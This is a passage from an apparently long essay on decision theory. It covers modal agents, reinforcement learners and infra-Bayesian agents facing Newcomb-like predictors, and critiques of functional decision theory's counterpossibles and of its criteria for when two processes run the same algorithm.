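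Modal agents can also fail when the predictor relies on proofs and the agent doesn't simulate it. Suppose one world pays the agent if PA proves that it presses a button, and another pays if PA proves that it doesn't. No modal agent gets paid in both, even though it knows which world it is in. A modal agent's acts depend only on what is provable, so if PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. PA can prove this conditional. If PA also proved that the agent acts differently in the two worlds, as getting paid in both requires, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

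In Agent Simulates Predictor, the obvious solution is for the agent to choose a policy before it runs the predictor. One policy is to run the predictor and then take whatever pays more. Another is to take one box even if it runs the predictor, whatever the result. If the predictor models the agent well enough to foresee the effects of either policy, the first earns $1,000 and the second earns $1,000,000.

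The agent may struggle to know when to choose, because it must decide early enough for the weaker predictor to follow its reasoning, but only after thinking long enough to know that the predictor will be right. An agent that relies entirely on proofs probably can't meet both conditions, because a proof that the predictor makes no mistakes is likely to be too long for the predictor to follow.

Choosing early also raises the question of who chooses first. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human. A human who knows this can write 9, because the agent will foresee it and write 1. An agent known to write 5 whatever the simulation shows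 would get 5, but one known to write 9 would get 9, so both players have an incentive to commit first.

### When part of the code is missing

These models partly answer the complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT relies on a theory yet to be worked out. If the predictor's program is available, an agent can often derive from it how the prediction depends on the agent's choice. This requires only ordinary logic and a safeguard against spurious proofs, not a theory of counterpossibles (conditionals about what would follow if a function had returned a different output).

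But the agent needs the whole program. Suppose that step 2 of the Newcomb program reads "fill the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing", and the code that generates the prediction is missing. "One box" then implies that the payoff is either $1,000,000 or $0, and the agent can't prove which. Slepnev's instructions give the agent no way to choose when it can't prove a definite payoff for every act. A record of 99% accuracy would not help, because it doesn't logically imply anything about the next prediction.

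An agent that ranks policies by expected utility, as in the original UDT, could still choose. *Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper that Demski co-wrote, uses a probabilistic UDT because Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that try to prove their own future reasoning trustworthy. A probabilistic agent can prove what each program that might fill the gap in step 2 would imply, but it still needs a credence in each program.

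## Can an agent learn from experience that a predictor tracks its policy?

An agent that meets the same predictor many times could vary what it does, observe what happens to the box, and use the results to set its credences. What it learns depends on what it varies, because the main theories need different kinds of data.

### What each theory needs to observe

EDT has the weakest data requirements. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, its followers only have to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what each one saw, chose and received. CDT requires an experiment in which someone assigns the acts at random, and FDT requires the decision rules to vary.

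CDT's experiment requires that the acts be assigned from outside, so that the predictor can't foresee them. Suppose that 60% of players would take one box if left alone and the rest would take both, and that the simulator predicts 99% of each group correctly. It fills 59.8% of the boxes. An experimenter then tosses a coin for each player and tells her what to take. The box is full for 59.8% of those told to take one box and for the same share of those told to take both. Two-boxers get $1,000 more on average, as CDT implies, but the coin has removed the correlation between act and prediction.

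The coin does the same to the passport reader's record. If equal numbers play from each country, the three kinds of data look like this:

| What the data record | Simulator | Passport reader |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose for themselves | Box full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers | Box full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers |
| A coin picks each act after the prediction | Box full equally often for both | Box full equally often for both |
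| A coin picks each decision rule before the prediction | Box full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers | Box full equally often for both |

Only the experiment on decision rules tells the two predictors apart.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding FDT's need for such experiments by using a version of EDT that conditions on the agent's decision rule but not on what she has observed. This version requires only ordinary observational data. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two theories seem to differ only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. But the theories also differ in the passport reader case, which is well defined, because this version of EDT still takes the correlation with nationality into account and recommends taking one box.

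Randomising acts can also mislead outside thought experiments. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days have fewer accidents, which more than makes up for the longer journeys. But if other drivers knew the car was careful every day, they would cut in front of it more often, which would make its journeys longer still and remove some of the safety benefit.

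### Learners that estimate the value of acts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. The reward usually depends on the situation and the act. Bell and colleagues study cases where it also depends directly on the program's policy, which here includes the probability of choosing each act.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's probability *p* of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. On average, the learner gets:

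- 10*p* in rounds when it takes one box
- 10*p* + 5 in rounds when it takes both

Its average over all rounds is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But whatever *p* is, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that keeps a running estimate of each act's value will come to rate two-boxing higher and choose it more often. If its policy settles, it will two-box every time and earn 5.

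Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the act that looks best, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select is the best act for an agent with that policy. Under any other policy, the learner's estimates would eventually show that a different act was doing better, and it would switch. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

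This result can fail to hold for a learner that stops experimenting early. Such a learner might settle on one-boxing because it never tried two-boxing often enough to learn that it pays more.

The result also depends on what information the predictor uses. Bell's predictor uses only the probabilities with which the learner chooses each act. If it instead predicted each act with a fixed accuracy, including acts the learner tried at random, the expected reward would depend only on the act, and an ordinary learner could learn to one-box. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple learners in a Newcomb-like problem learned the act with the highest expected reward.

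Some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose the man Death is looking for gets 10 if he avoids Death and nothing if he doesn't, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the man's policy gives it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by a fair coin toss, which is worth 5 on average. A learner that takes the act that looks best, apart from occasional experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge to any policy if it keeps experimenting.

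Another common kind of learner does mix its acts, giving better-looking acts a higher probability and becoming more decisive over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of nothing. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found this policy if it became decisive slowly enough. But they constructed another problem, with three acts, in which this learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy there is to mix the acts evenly, and whenever the learner gets close to this policy, what it learns moves it away again.

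### Trying out whole policies

A learner can avoid learning to two-box by estimating the value of policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider.

A human player could test this by picking a policy at random before the predictor examines her, keeping it for several rounds, trying the other for several more, and comparing her winnings. She will win more by one-boxing against the simulator and by two-boxing against the passport reader, so she doesn't have to know in advance which one she faces.

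This can be an expensive way to find out. Suppose she is a Scot who thinks the two predictors equally likely, and the simulator never makes a mistake. As long as she takes only the one box, both predictors fill it and she learns nothing. To tell them apart, she has to adopt two-boxing for a round. If she is facing the simulator, she gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she is facing the passport reader, she gets an extra $1,000 in this round and every later one. The test is worthwhile on average only if she expects to play more than 999 rounds in all. An English player would learn much more cheaply, because the passport reader would leave the box empty the first time she took only that box.

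### Hypotheses that leave something open

A program with many possible policies can't try them all, so it needs hypotheses about how its environment responds. Guarantees that a learner will do well usually assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out that this assumption can fail when another agent can predict the learner, because the learner's environment then contains something at least as complex as the learner.

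Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, lets hypotheses be incomplete. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent judges each policy by how well it does under the distribution that is worst for that policy.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an early post on the approach, represents a predictor with a separate environment for each policy it might have predicted. Newcomb's problem needs two environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box. This alone gives bad advice, because the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The post therefore adds a rule that if the agent acts against its environment's prediction, the history ends in "Nirvana", which counts as infinite reward.

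| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nirvana's infinite reward stops a wrong prediction from being the worst case, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. The agent never expects to reach Nirvana.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a later post, does not need infinite rewards. It treats a mismatch between the agent's action and the prediction as a contradiction and assigns that branch zero probability. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss, and a branch with zero probability adds nothing to that loss, so it again takes one box.

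The hypothesis assumes that the act and the prediction match, much as FDT's graph assumes an arrow. But the agent can consider this hypothesis alongside others, such as one in which the box is full whatever the agent does. If the agent ever takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000, it can rule out a perfect predictor.

The guarantee applies to repeated play. An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. If the hypotheses it considers include one that describes Newcomb's problem, it can achieve low regret in the repeated problem only by converging to one-boxing.

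Whether a practical algorithm can achieve low regret is a separate question, answered so far only for fairly simple problems. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed an algorithm for one family of repeated choices and proved a limit on its regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, developed a more general theory in which each choice can be a whole policy for the coming episode, and the environment can react to everything that has happened. In some of their cases, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. They don't address how much computing time such cases need in general. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case with linear rewards and constraints, but showed that several slightly more general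 problems are NP-hard, so those problems probably have no fast algorithm.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests a working agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the visible box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the break-even point for these prizes. But the experimenters told it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and they say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent could learn from experience that a predictor tracks its policy.

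### Predictions about situations that never arise

Transparent boxes are harder for this approach. Suppose a perfect predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. Even an agent that would take one box has to consider an environment where the predictor expects it to take both and so always leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box there, so it never contradicts the prediction and can't rule this environment out when working out its worst case. Whatever it would do with a full box, it can guarantee itself only the visible $1,000.

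*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* compares this with a predictor that leaves the box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. If that prediction is wrong, the agent sees the empty box and disproves the prediction by taking only that box. In the model, the best policy is then to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent collects $1,001,000. Bomb has the same structure if the predictor considered how the agent would respond to the bomb, although an agent that proved the prediction wrong by taking Left would not survive to play again.

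Learning also works in counterfactual mugging. The coin lands heads half the time, so the agent has many chances to contradict a wrong prediction about whether it would pay, and it learns to pay.

In the post, the condition that separates these cases is called pseudocausality. Roughly, it fails if some worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never occur under the worse policy. When it holds, an agent that does as well as possible in the infra-Bayesian model will also, over many rounds, approach the best result in the original problem.

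A predictor that makes mistakes can be easier to learn about than a perfect one. Suppose it accidentally fills the transparent box in 1% of the rounds in which it expects two-boxing. An agent that would take one box when the transparent box is full then has occasional chances to demonstrate this. The probability that the agent sees no full box in *n* such rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 rounds and less than 1% for 500. With enough rounds, taking one box when the transparent box is full becomes the best policy in the model too.

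Even with a perfect predictor, an agent that tried out whole policies could discover that the box is full once it adopts the right one. To do so, it would have to change how it responds to something it had never seen. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar puzzle, in which the environment simulates the agent to determine whether it would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have and −1 if it wouldn't. It may never experience a history of zero rewards, but its policy for such a history still affects its reward.

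### Can a follower of CDT learn that it is being predicted?

The 2026 essay on a pragmatic version of FDT argues that an agent following CDT can never learn from experience that a predictor tracks its policy. In its example, a predictor runs its program before the agent chooses, runs the same program again afterwards, and then looks at what the agent did. The two outputs and the agent's choice match every time. According to the essay, the agent can't model them as matching, however often it sees this happen.

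That is too strong as a claim about the agent's beliefs. A CDT agent can notice that the predictor was right in 990 of the last 1,000 rounds and expect it to be right again. But the essay is correct about how the agent compares its options. CDT holds the probability *p* of a full box fixed, so the prediction is right with probability *p* if the agent imagines taking one box and 1 − *p* if it imagines taking both. These add up to 1, so they can't both be 99%. An agent that is sure it will take both boxes can be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw this, but it must then conclude that if it took one box instead, the prediction would have only a 1% chance of being right.

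Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, whom the essay cites, showed in 2021 that this can cost an agent money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted she would not buy, and its predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so she must think at least one of them has a 50% or higher chance of containing it. CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, so it recommends buying it for $1. But the box she buys contains money only 25% of the time, so she loses 25 cents on average. If her purchases don't affect later predictions, she could lose about $250 over 1,000 rounds, correctly expect to lose again, and still buy another box.

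Some kinds of experience would change CDT's advice. If the predictor relies on the agent's past choices, the agent can learn that one-boxing today causes a full box tomorrow. The agent could also choose by tossing a coin after the predictor has left. If the predictor is still right 99% of the time, the agent has run the kind of experiment that CDT relies on, and the result suggests that its act affects the box. A hidden trapdoor or a predictor that can foresee coin tosses would explain this result better than time travel.

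An agent that uses CDT can also assign itself decision rules before each prediction and learn that the predictions track those rules. That gives it a reason to bind itself before the next prediction, but no reason to take only one box if it reaches the boxes unbound.

### When there is only one round

A player who meets the predictor once can't compare policies, and she sees the result only after she has chosen. If she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, she has strong evidence that the predictor wasn't simulating her, but she has no later round in which to use it. If she is a Scot who takes one box and finds the million, she still can't tell whether the predictor simulated her or read her passport. Limits on long-run regret don't help her, because they allow large losses in the first round. She has to rely on what she already believes about such predictors, including anything she has learned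 from other people's records.

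## Is there a fact about when a prediction depends on a decision procedure?

A player with only one round must rely on her beliefs about whether the prediction depends on her decision procedure. Those beliefs can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about whether it does, and several critics of FDT doubt that there is.

### Supposing something mathematically false

To evaluate taking both boxes, a follower of FDT supposes that her decision function returns "both boxes" for her inputs. If the function really returns "one box", this supposition is necessarily false, like 2 + 2 = 5, so a conditional that begins with it is a counterpossible.

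FDT supposes that the agent's decision function returns a certain output, rather than that the agent performs a certain act. *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT favours refusing because, if the function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably never make the threat. In most of the scenarios that count in favour of refusing, the agent therefore receives no threat to refuse.

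Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such suppositions, and gives three reasons to think it will be hard. One is that when mathematicians suppose something false in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose FDT in fact recommends taking one box. On this approach, it is true that if FDT recommended taking both, the opaque box would be empty, but it is equally true that the box would contain $1,000,000, and that it would contain a round square.

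MacAskill finds a similar problem when he tries to picture the situation. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would probably have no atoms and nothing of value. But FDT's supporters want the agent to picture an ordinary room with an empty box.

Schwarz also worries that the supposition makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which together with the function's definition implies that the function returns "one box". That outcome should therefore have a probability of 1. But she has also supposed that the function returns "both boxes", so that outcome has a probability of 1 too, and the probabilities of incompatible outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives the rule of maximizing expected utility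 from simpler constraints on preferences. Schwarz doubts that they could, because Joyce's theorem assumes that the probabilities remain coherent and that supposing an act makes it certain.

The remaining worry is how far a supposed change in FDT's recommendation should extend to other problems. Imagine that an agent faces one Newcomb problem with a visible $1,000 and another with $1,001. If she supposes that FDT recommends taking both boxes in the first, should she still suppose that it recommends taking one box in the second? If she supposes that the second recommendation changes too, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

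*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that there are many ways to interpret such a supposition. If 6288 + 1048 is literally not 7336, subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0. Addition might instead have a single exception for this pair of numbers, or "1048" might name a different number. Similarly, in a world where FDT recommends taking both boxes, FDT might have a single exception, it might be a different procedure altogether, or "FDT" might name something else.

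### Can anyone reason about impossible cases?

Demski answers the worry about probability by pointing to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities don't have to be consistent with everything that follows from what the agent already knows. But Demski says that researchers have so far used the method only to define conditionals that are closer to EDT's. Such conditionals describe what an agent should expect on learning that her function returns "both boxes", which may differ from what would be true if it did.

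A commenter on LessWrong suggests that tests for prime numbers already use counterpossibles. In a common test, a number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so it has less than a one in a million chance of passing ten. When a prime passes all ten, "it would probably have failed if it weren't prime" is a counterpossible. But the person running the test doesn't yet know that the number is prime, and the one in four bound comes from a theorem about numbers that aren't prime, so she can reason this way without imagining a world where a particular prime has factors. An agent who is still deliberating is also uncertain about a mathematical fact, so the example supports the kind of conditional Demski describes.

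*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes using the contradictions to rule out recommendations. Each possible recommendation is supposed in turn and discarded if it would let you prove 0 = 1, and whatever remains is what FDT really recommends. The essay admits that this probably won't work, partly because nobody has written down axioms for FDT and because failing to prove that a supposition is consistent doesn't show that it leads to a contradiction. The proposal also gets the order wrong, because FDT is supposed to arrive at a recommendation by comparing what would happen under each output. If only one output is left to compare, something else must already have determined the recommendation.

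Supporters of FDT often respond that CDT has the same trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a follower of CDT imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is also impossible. Schwarz replies that causal theorists don't need to imagine this. When they ask what would happen if an agent took one box, they can imagine that her decision function returned "one box" too.

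Demski once argued that physics is mathematics, so questions about what would have happened physically are also about impossible mathematics. Another commenter replied that you can describe a physical system with equations and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and gave up the argument.

CDT is somewhat vague too. In David Lewis's version, the agent considers the closest possible world in which she acts differently, and commenters on LessWrong ask what makes one world closer than another. They also find Pearl's definition of an intervention somewhat circular. But experimenters can intervene without a perfect definition, and they usually agree about the results, whereas nobody has made a function return a different value to see what happens. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, which defends FDT against its critics, leaves this question to people who know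 the research better.

### The kind of agent who chooses this

Schwarz asks why the agent needs to suppose something impossible when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here." Some possible agents do take one box, so this supposition isn't mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares can't use it because they assume that a follower of FDT is certain she follows FDT and holds this fixed whatever else she supposes. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason but says they don't give one.

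The suggestion works well for the simulator, which would have made a different prediction about a different kind of agent, and for the passport reader, which wouldn't have. But it doesn't give FDT's answer in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If one twin had been a different kind of agent, the other could still have been just as she is, so the suggestion implies that each twin should defect. To recommend cooperation, FDT has to suppose that the function's output changes everywhere the function runs.

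Schwarz's Procreation case shows an uncomfortable result of this. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, and the man would then not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

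Suppose the man values a life without children at 100, a life with them at 60, and not existing at 0. Suppose there was a 30% chance that his father would have had him even if FDT had advised against having children. Under FDT, he compares 60 for having children with 0.3 × 100 = 30 for not having them. Under CDT, he compares 60 with 100, because he already exists.

If the man supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's decision stays the same and he should remain childless. Schwarz's suggestion therefore avoids advising him to have children, but it also stops recommending that twins cooperate. The father is much like a twin who chose earlier. One difference is that the man knows what his father chose, while the prisoner doesn't know what her twin will choose. Timeless decision theory could use this difference to recommend cooperating with the twin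 and not having children. FDT can't, because it also recommends leaving the thousand behind when the million is visible.

A commenter objects that the story leads to an infinite regress. If the man's father had children for the same reason, his grandfather must have followed FDT too, and so on. Schwarz replies that the story isn't contradictory, because people in it sometimes make mistakes. But the story does seem to need a mistake somewhere. If the first man in the family to follow FDT knew that his father hadn't, he would have had no reason to make himself miserable by having children, and the line would have ended with him unless he failed to follow the theory. The line could continue if he wrongly believed that his father had followed FDT.

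Schwarz says that followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT in this case. Defenders of FDT reply that this comparison assumes the follower of CDT had a father who followed FDT. If fathers and sons always follow the same theory, a son in a CDT family has only a 30% chance of being born, and his expected value before birth is 30, compared with 60 for a son in an FDT family. Schwarz can answer that people who were never born don't face the choice, so the dispute is again about whether a theory should judge policies or acts.

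### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

Even if someone explained how to suppose a different output, the agent would still need to know which things in the world compute her function. MacAskill denies that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then outputs its negative, but if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours. MacAskill thinks these are two interpretations of the same physical process, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He concludes that whether the predictor ran the player's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, so FDT could recommend taking either one box or both.

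The conclusion doesn't follow from this example. Under either interpretation, both displays depend on the same sum, because if the sum had been different, its negative would have been different too. The same is true of a simulation whose outputs someone has relabelled. Even if we describe it as computing the opposite of the player's choice, its output still varies with her choice, and the same electrical signal still leads the predictor to fill the box.

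A commenter on MacAskill's critique makes a similar point about a player whose simulation answers in French. If she outputs "one box" when the simulation outputs "une boîte", the predictor fills the box. She and the simulation may also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences don't matter unless the prize depends on them.

Another commenter offers a practical test, by which two calculators run the same algorithm in the relevant sense if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter applies this test to two programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. One program is written in C, and the other in a language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters.

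1. The first program assumes that its decision procedure returns "cooperate" in the red room.
2. It swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the calculation that led to this output. The steps are still valid, so the procedure also returns "cooperate" in the blue room.
3. Translating the program into the other language doesn't change what it does, so the second program cooperates too.

The same reasoning shows that if one defects, both do. The first program therefore cooperates, without needing to determine whether the two are "really" the same algorithm.

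MacAskill's argument is more troubling when too many physical processes match the agent's decision function. On many accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if the states of one can be mapped onto the states of the other. So many mappings are possible that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function. Supposing that the function had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, which could change the value of the outcome for reasons unrelated to her choice.

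Demski agrees that a good account of computation must avoid this, and considers it one of the main obstacles. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggests an account by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a physical system runs an algorithm only if its parts affect one another in the pattern the algorithm specifies, even in states the system never enters. This rules out most accidental matches, because the economy would also have to respond correctly to many other inputs. Demski adds that he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, though this will reassure only people who share that view.

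Even an account of when two algorithms are the same would not cover predictors that use only a rough model of the player. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether your brother's algorithm would give a different output if yours did, or whether changing one version of the AI model Claude would change the next. He thinks that if the predictor isn't running an exact simulation, there is no fact about whether its answer would have been different if yours had been, so FDT has no advice to give.

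Someone who can see how the predictor's model works can sometimes tell that the prediction depends on the player's decision procedure. For example, a simulation might leave out the player's memories of school but copy the calculation that determines her choice. She can then suppose that this calculation has a different result, which would change both her act and the prediction. But two brothers who merely tend to think alike may not share such a calculation, and FDT has no rule for how much similarity is enough for dependence.

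Bentham's Bulldog also finds a paradox in the case of a twin who was psychologically identical to the agent until their prisoner's dilemma and who then defects. Since the twin has defected, the agent should defect too. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. This loop arises only if her choice determines whether the algorithms are the same. If neither knows what the other will do and both run the same function on the same inputs, then under FDT she should compare the outcome where both cooperate with the one where both defect. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this reply and asks what she has most reason to do given *all* the facts. A defender of FDT doesn't have to answer that, since the theory's advice is based on what she knows.

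### Can a tiny change flip the advice?

MacAskill also objects that FDT treats predictors very differently from other sources of correlation, even though there is no sharp line between them. Suppose a physical process, like the smoking lesion, makes people more likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another agent examines this process and puts the money in if the process will make the player take one box. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking one box instead, and asks why it should matter that the money arrives through another agent.

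It shouldn't, and the commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that under FDT it doesn't. The process still happens before the player decides, and a different output from her procedure wouldn't have changed it. The agent who examines the process is in the same position as the passport reader.

MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. It starts with the bare physical process, which becomes slightly more complicated at each step until it is a full predictor that reasons about the player. At some step, FDT's advice changes from taking two boxes to taking one. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference.

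Several commenters point out that the best option can always change abruptly. If one of two hotels gradually raises its price, a traveller will at some point switch to the other. Demski makes the same point about expected utility, where an act worth 0.999 loses to an act worth 1 but would win after a small improvement.

This answers MacAskill's objection if dependence increases gradually. We can measure its strength by how much a one-boxing procedure raises the probability of a full box. The advice then changes where the two options have nearly the same expected value. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is worth $500 less than two-boxing when the strength is 0.05%, the same at 0.1%, and $500 more at 0.15%.

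But MacAskill describes a point at which a system begins "instantiating the right sort of algorithm". If dependence is all or nothing, its strength could jump from 0 to 98% at that point, raising the value of one-boxing by $980,000. The hotel example doesn't address this jump, because the hotel's price never jumps.

Large jumps do occur in ordinary causation. Cutting a thin wire can stop a switch from controlling a lamp, but you can find the wire and test the switch before and after cutting it. For a predictor that examines players, a similar test would be to assign decision rules at random and measure how strongly the predictions follow the rules at each step of MacAskill's sequence, whether or not anyone calls the system an agent. No such experiment would show how much a distant twin can differ from the agent before FDT should stop recommending cooperation.

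### Replacing impossible worlds with expectations

The agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking how much money she would expect if she *learned* that her procedure returned "one box". But as Bentham's Bulldog points out, an agent who does this is following the updateless version of EDT, which recommends taking one box against the gene reader and advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT's supporters must therefore either explain the impossible suppositions or accept recommendations they have criticized EDT for making.

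Defenders of FDT might try to count only what the agent's output tells her about other algorithms. Since a lesion isn't an algorithm, she could smoke. Bentham's Bulldog responds by adding an algorithm that checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The output of the agent's procedure is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so she should again refuse to smoke. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of how closely algorithms are related that doesn't rely on how often their decisions match or on irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same jokes, and sees nothing else the measure could rely on.

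One possibility is that a prediction depends on a decision procedure when the prediction can be proved from the procedure's output. In the example of the red and blue rooms, the program deduces the twin's choice from its own, whereas "my procedure returns 'smoke'" implies nothing about the algorithm that checks for the lesion. The commenter who gave the example stresses that the deduction doesn't use statistical correlations. Modal UDT works similarly, but needs the code.

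Another possible reply is that the two versions of the theory would agree if the agent knew more about herself. Suppose she knows which procedure she runs, and that 30% of the people who run it carry the gene. If she then learns that the procedure returns "both boxes", she should still think she has a 30% chance of carrying the gene. But she has learned what a simulation of her would have returned. She would therefore take both boxes against the gene reader and one box against the simulator, as FDT recommends. A program might have this information about itself, but people almost never do, so Bentham's Bulldog's argument still applies to them.

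FDT's supporters could also accept the updateless version of EDT, which they can state with ordinary probabilities. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests in a footnote that using EDT to work out which commitments are worth making "just works". But supporters would have to stop using the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT, and they would no longer have a general reason to treat the gene reader differently from the simulator.

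### Looking for a match in practice

Pragmatic FDT, the 2026 version that falls back on CDT, tries to avoid both impossible worlds and an abstract definition of sameness. An agent who follows it takes four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match her own decision procedure.
3. For each one, find the policy that would be best if choosing it also fixed what the other process does. Weight this by the probability that the match is real, and assume that the world behaves as CDT expects if it isn't.
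4. Follow the best of these policies if it beats CDT's recommendation. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

Two processes match if they compute the same function once you relabel their inputs and outputs. Let *f* be the agent's procedure, *g* the other process and φ the relabelling. Then *f* and *g* match if *g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)) for every relevant input *x*. MacAskill's calculators meet this condition if φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of each output.

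The match only needs to cover the inputs that matter to the decision. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer and differently to everything else. The agent must also be able to gain from the match, so she can ignore a coincidental resemblance to the US economy unless she learns how to use it.

To find matches, she compares processes the way people already compare programs. An exact copy is the easiest case, followed by the same code on another machine. Bubble sort and quicksort are different programs, but both put a list in order. If she can't see inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one where it behaves differently from her own process.

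The recommendations change as the predictor improves:

| What the player faces | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A predictor that uses only nationality | Both boxes |
| A shrewd person with good instincts | Usually both boxes |
| A full simulator | One box |
| A full simulator, when the player can tell whether she is simulated | One box if simulated, both if real |

MacAskill worried about one sudden change of advice, and here there are two. The first occurs when the predictor starts simulating the player, because that creates a useful match between them. The second occurs when she can tell the simulation from reality, because she no longer has to let the match govern her real choice. In this last case she gets $1,001,000, but only because the predictor is wrong about her, so she can't also assume that its 99% record applies to her.

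Pragmatic FDT is more usable than the original because it specifies what to look for and what to do when the search fails. But testing inputs and outputs isn't enough to establish dependence. Suppose two books list the answers to a thousand sums. A clerk copied one from a calculator, while someone filled the other with random digits and happened to get every answer right. Both books match the calculator, but only the clerk's depends on it, and you can't tell that without knowing how the books were made.

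The same difficulty arises with a gene that has matched every choice so far. Pragmatic FDT doesn't count this match as dependence, because nobody has seen the gene change with someone's decision. Nobody has seen a distant twin's choice change with the agent's decision either, but pragmatic FDT counts that match because the two run the same code. It therefore relies on experiments in one case and on similar structure in the other. A player whose predictor has seen only her promises and tips may have neither, and would then have to judge for herself whether the prediction depends on her decision procedure, which is the gap FDT's critics complained about.

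Getting this judgement wrong can still do harm with CDT as a fallback. With a million dollars at stake, even a 1% chance that a match is real justifies taking one box. A player who dismisses every uncertain match will two-box when the theory's own weighting favours one-boxing.

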